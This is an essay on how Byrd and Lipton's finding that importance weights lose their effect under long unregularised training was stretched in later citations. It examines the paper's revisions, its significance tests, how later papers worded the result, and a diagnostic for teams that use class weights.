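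If the model can rank every training pair correctly, the effect of such weights should fade with continued training, as it does on other separable data. If people disagree, the pairs are not separable, and the weights can have a lasting effect. Suppose seven raters in ten prefer answer A and three prefer answer B. The logistic loss is lowest when A's score is higher by $\log(7/3)\approx 0.85$. If the three come from a group under-represented by a factor of three, giving them a weight of 3 changes the best difference to $\log(7/9)\approx -0.25$, and the model comes to prefer B. Alignment runs are usually short and human preferences are noisy, so in most runs the weights probably still affect the model when training stops.

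## How did a finding about long, unregularised training become a general belief?

Byrd and Lipton reported that the effect of importance weights fades when a network without an L2 penalty or batch normalisation trains for hundreds of epochs. Some later papers leave out these conditions and cite Byrd and Lipton for the broader claim that weighting does not work in deep learning, or on complex data. A few papers can show how the wording changed, but not how many people came to believe the broader claim.

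### From "all datasets" to "many practical datasets"

Byrd and Lipton first posted their paper in December 2018 under the title *Weighted Risk Minimization and Deep Learning*. In the abstract, they asked what weighting does in realistic deep networks, "for which all datasets are separable". By 2019 they had changed the title to the present one, which is a question, and the clause to "for which many practical datasets are separable".

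The difference matters because weights keep their effect when the network can't separate the data. Read literally, the first version applies the finding to every classification task, while the second allows for tasks where weights keep working.

The surrounding claims became more careful too. In the preprint, weighting seemed to have no meaningful effect on the final solutions. In the introduction to the retitled paper, Byrd and Lipton write that weighting "may or may not have any effect", depending on early stopping, regularisation and batch normalisation. They end by advising practitioners to "exercise caution", and they acknowledge that several others had found weighting useful in deep networks. Their examples include the label-shift method that Lipton helped develop in 2018 and a reinforcement-learning method that replays some past experiences more often than others.

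Other sentences in the paper are easier to quote out of context. In their list of contributions, Byrd and Lipton say their results "call into question the standard application of importance weighting" in deep networks. They also conclude that weighting the loss "fails to correct for training set class imbalance", in a sentence that mentions neither the length of training nor regularisation. Someone who read only that sentence would conclude that weighting fails in general.

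Their summary of the main experiment is also stronger than their statistics. They write that, after enough epochs, the effect of most weightings is "indistinguishable" from that of unweighted training. One version of the paper includes significance tests on the share of test images that the networks labelled as dogs, comparing eight weightings with no weighting:

| Weighting | t-statistic, no regularisation | t-statistic, L2 penalty |
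|---|---|---|
| 256:1 | −1.06 | −18.32 |
| 64:1 | 6.55 | −4.89 |
| 16:1 | −0.68 | 0.93 |
| 4:1 | −2.02 | 2.38 |
| 1:4 | 4.27 | −1.40 |
| 1:16 | 6.35 | 1.26 |
| 1:64 | 0.27 | 8.50 |
| 1:256 | 3.10 | 14.90 |

Without regularisation, four of the eight weightings (64:1, 1:4, 1:16 and 1:256) differ from unweighted training at the 5% level. But the differences don't follow the weights. The two largest, at 64:1 and 1:16, go in the same direction although those weightings favour opposite classes. With the L2 penalty, the strongest weightings push the share in opposite directions, as expected. The data therefore support Byrd and Lipton's statement that there is no clear correlation between the weights and the predictions after long training, but not the stronger claim that the networks are indistinguishable.

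### How later papers worded it

| Year | Paper | Wording | Conditions in the same passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Fang and colleagues | Weighting "cannot work well" on complex data | None |
| 2021 | Wang and colleagues | Overparameterised models ignore the weights | No regularisation, cross-entropy loss |
| 2022 | Zhai and colleagues | Reweighting "Does Not Improve Over ERM" (title) | None in the title |
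| 2024 | Kimura and Hino | The effect of weighting diminishes | Extended training; partly restored by L2 and batch normalisation |
| 2025 | Vo | The results "call into question the utility of importance weighting" | Prolonged training, given earlier in the abstract |
| 2026 | Fang and colleagues | Weighting "often degrades" on complex data and deep models | None |
| 2026 | Zhao and Thrampoulidis | Weighting fails to change the end of training but helps early | Overparameterised networks, training to convergence |

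The two papers that leave out the conditions when they describe the finding share some authors, and both use the finding to motivate a new way of estimating weights. The wording did not just get stronger each year.

Fang and colleagues (2020) write that weighting works very well when the data are simple, for example when a linear model is enough, and cite Byrd and Lipton for its failure on complex data. Byrd and Lipton's experiments don't support that division, since the weights also lost their influence when logistic regression was trained on points in a plane. The complexity of the data matters only if it determines whether the model can fit them.

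Fang and colleagues then attribute the failure to weight estimation, which Byrd and Lipton did not test because they set every weight by hand. The citation therefore supports neither the condition (complex data) nor the cause (bad estimates). Estimating weights for images may well be a real problem, and Fang and colleagues give their own evidence for it, but it is a different problem from the one Byrd and Lipton studied.

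Their discussion of the kinds of shift contains a related inconsistency. They explain that covariate shift does harm because the network's expressive power is limited, so it concentrates on the inputs that are common in training. Two paragraphs later, they say label noise does harm because an overparameterised network can fit any training data, even with random labels. If the network's expressive power is limited, weights affect which errors it makes, as they do for a straight line. Byrd and Lipton's finding applies when the network can fit all the training data and so need not make any training errors. Which case holds depends on the network, the data and the length of training, so a paper on weighting in deep learning has to establish this before attributing a failure to the estimates.

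### Arguing against a "popular belief"

The clearest evidence that a general belief existed comes from Wang and colleagues, who set out to refute it. In their introduction, they write that the evidence "has led some to wonder" whether weighting is fundamentally incompatible with models that fit all their training data. By their conclusion, the same idea has become a "popular belief". Neither passage cites anyone who held it. They also had a reason to present the view as widespread, since that made their result more surprising. The phrase is therefore weak evidence of what most researchers thought.

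They state Byrd and Lipton's conditions accurately, including the absence of regularisation, and add the exponentially tailed loss, which the original paper had left implicit. But they also write that weighting is ineffective in "the current deep learning paradigm", which they describe as overparameterised models fitting the training data or coming very close. That description fit many networks of the time, but many others were stopped earlier or trained with a strong penalty, so the claim extends a result about one way of training to the whole field.

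Wang and colleagues describe Byrd and Lipton's linear models as overparameterised, although logistic regression on points in a plane has only three parameters and the experiment used 1,024 points. The weights lost their effect in these models because the points were separable. Overparameterisation is one way to make data separable, and later papers often refer to it instead of separability.

The second change concerns the theory. Wang and colleagues credit Xu and colleagues with showing that nonlinear classifiers trained with gradient descent also ignore importance weights when the data are separable. But Xu and colleagues' theorem for nonlinear networks is about the parameters that minimise the weighted loss under a penalty that shrinks to zero, and gradient descent may not find them. This summary made the finding look like a proven property of trained networks, when the proof for ordinary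 networks was still incomplete.

### Later summaries and a replication

The title of Zhai and colleagues' 2022 paper, *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, presents the failure as settled. The theorems have conditions on the length of training, the strength of any penalty and the limits of the weights, but the title omits them. A reader who sees only the title in a bibliography gets the general claim. Zhao and Thrampoulidis, for example, list the paper among follow-up works without discussing its assumptions.

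Kimura and Hino give one of the more careful accounts. They report that the effect of weighting fades over long training and that an L2 penalty and batch normalisation partly restore it, but they don't say how long the training has to be. They mention that the finding also holds for transformer-based language models, but not that it appeared there only after training for far longer than the usual few epochs. In their conclusion, they list it as a negative result showing that weighting does not work well "in some cases". They also write that the behaviour of weighting in large language models is "not yet understood", so they did not think the 2019 experiments had answered the question for all deep networks.

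Kimura and Hino's account of the 2020 estimation method shows how easily such details change. They describe the method as training a layer of the network to output the weights, and they report a finding that approximating the weights with a neural network introduces bias. The original method estimated the weights with kernel mean matching, which does not model them, and the bias came from the network that supplied the features. Their survey mentions kernel mean matching a few pages later.

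The most striking gap between results and summary is in the 2025 replication. Vo ends the abstract by questioning whether weighting is useful to practitioners who face "real-world distributional shifts". Byrd and Lipton had questioned the *standard application* of weighting, which leaves open that another application might work. Vo's wider claim rests partly on the covariate-shift experiment, in which even the network trained without shift did no better than chance. Vo takes this in the abstract to suggest "inherent challenges" in weighting complex data, but in the discussion suspects that the data set was unsuitable and says that it does not allow solid conclusions.

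Fang and colleagues (2026) soften "cannot work well" to "often degrades", but still attribute the problem to complex data and cite the same source. Byrd and Lipton do describe test accuracy under label shift falling in some cases as the benefit of the weights wears off. This decline depends on the number of epochs, so the remedy would be to stop training earlier, whereas Fang and colleagues propose estimating the weights from better features.

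Zhao and Thrampoulidis call the situation "a nuanced picture" and fairly cite Byrd and Lipton both for the failure of importance weighting at convergence and for the gains from early stopping. Their title, *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, includes the early-stopping condition that other summaries dropped.

### Three claims behind one citation

These papers use Byrd and Lipton's result to support three claims that can be true or false independently:

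- **Weights have no effect in the limit.** Weighted and unweighted training end at the same classifier, or at classifiers that differ no more than two random seeds would. This is what Byrd and Lipton tested.
- **Weights do not improve accuracy.** The weighted classifier may be different, but it is no better on the test distribution.
- **Weights cannot be estimated.** The right weights would help, but nobody can compute them well enough for images or text.

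The first claim does not imply the second, because people can stop training before the limit. In Byrd and Lipton's label-shift test, weighting helped early in training and the benefit faded later. The second claim can also be true when the first is false. Wen and colleagues' linear models responded to their weights but did not improve significantly on most data sets. The third claim is not about what a network does with correct weights, which is all that experiments with hand-set weights could test.

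One extra training run can often show whether the weights have lost their effect or something else is wrong. Suppose a classifier has 90 examples of class A and 10 of class B, and weights of 0.556 and 5 give no better balanced accuracy than no weights. The team can then train a third network with the weights swapped, so that A gets the 5. If all three networks agree about as often as networks that differ only in their random seed, the weights have lost their effect, and the team should stop earlier, raise the penalty, subsample or change the loss. If the swapped network predicts A much more often, the weights do have an effect. In that case, the unweighted classifier may already have been close to the best one, or the ten B examples may be too few to carry half of the total weight. Estimation error can't explain either result, because the weights come from counting examples.

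When the weights are unknown, as they usually are under covariate shift, the team also needs to compare estimated weights with true ones. It can do this by creating an artificial shift, for which it knows the true weights, and training one model with each set. A large gap between the two models' results supports the third claim. If even the true weights don't help, a better estimator won't either. Fang and colleagues ran this comparison for label shift in 2020 and found that training with the true weights worked about as well as training without weights.

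### Did people stop using weights?

Practitioners seem to have kept using importance weighting, though the evidence is thin. In 2019, Byrd and Lipton wrote that weighted training had "remained a standard technique" as deep learning spread. In 2026, Zhao and Thrampoulidis called class weights "widely adopted", and Fang and colleagues called importance weighting "a widely used technique". New applications also kept appearing. The extensions that Fang and colleagues cite include two from 2025, one for aligning language models and one for learning from data in which only some positive examples have labels.

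All of these remarks come from papers about weighting, whose authors have reason to describe it as common, and none includes a count. Better evidence would be the share of published training code that passes class weights to the loss, measured before and after 2019.

Teams may also have little reason to change their practice. Zhao and Thrampoulidis note that people commonly raise the class weights to a power that they tune by trial. A team that tunes this power on validation data will get a value near zero when weights are useless and a larger one when they help, even if it hasn't read the theory. If it also stops training at the best validation score, it may never reach the stage at which the weights stop mattering. Such a team could accept all of Byrd and Lipton's findings and still weight its classes as before.
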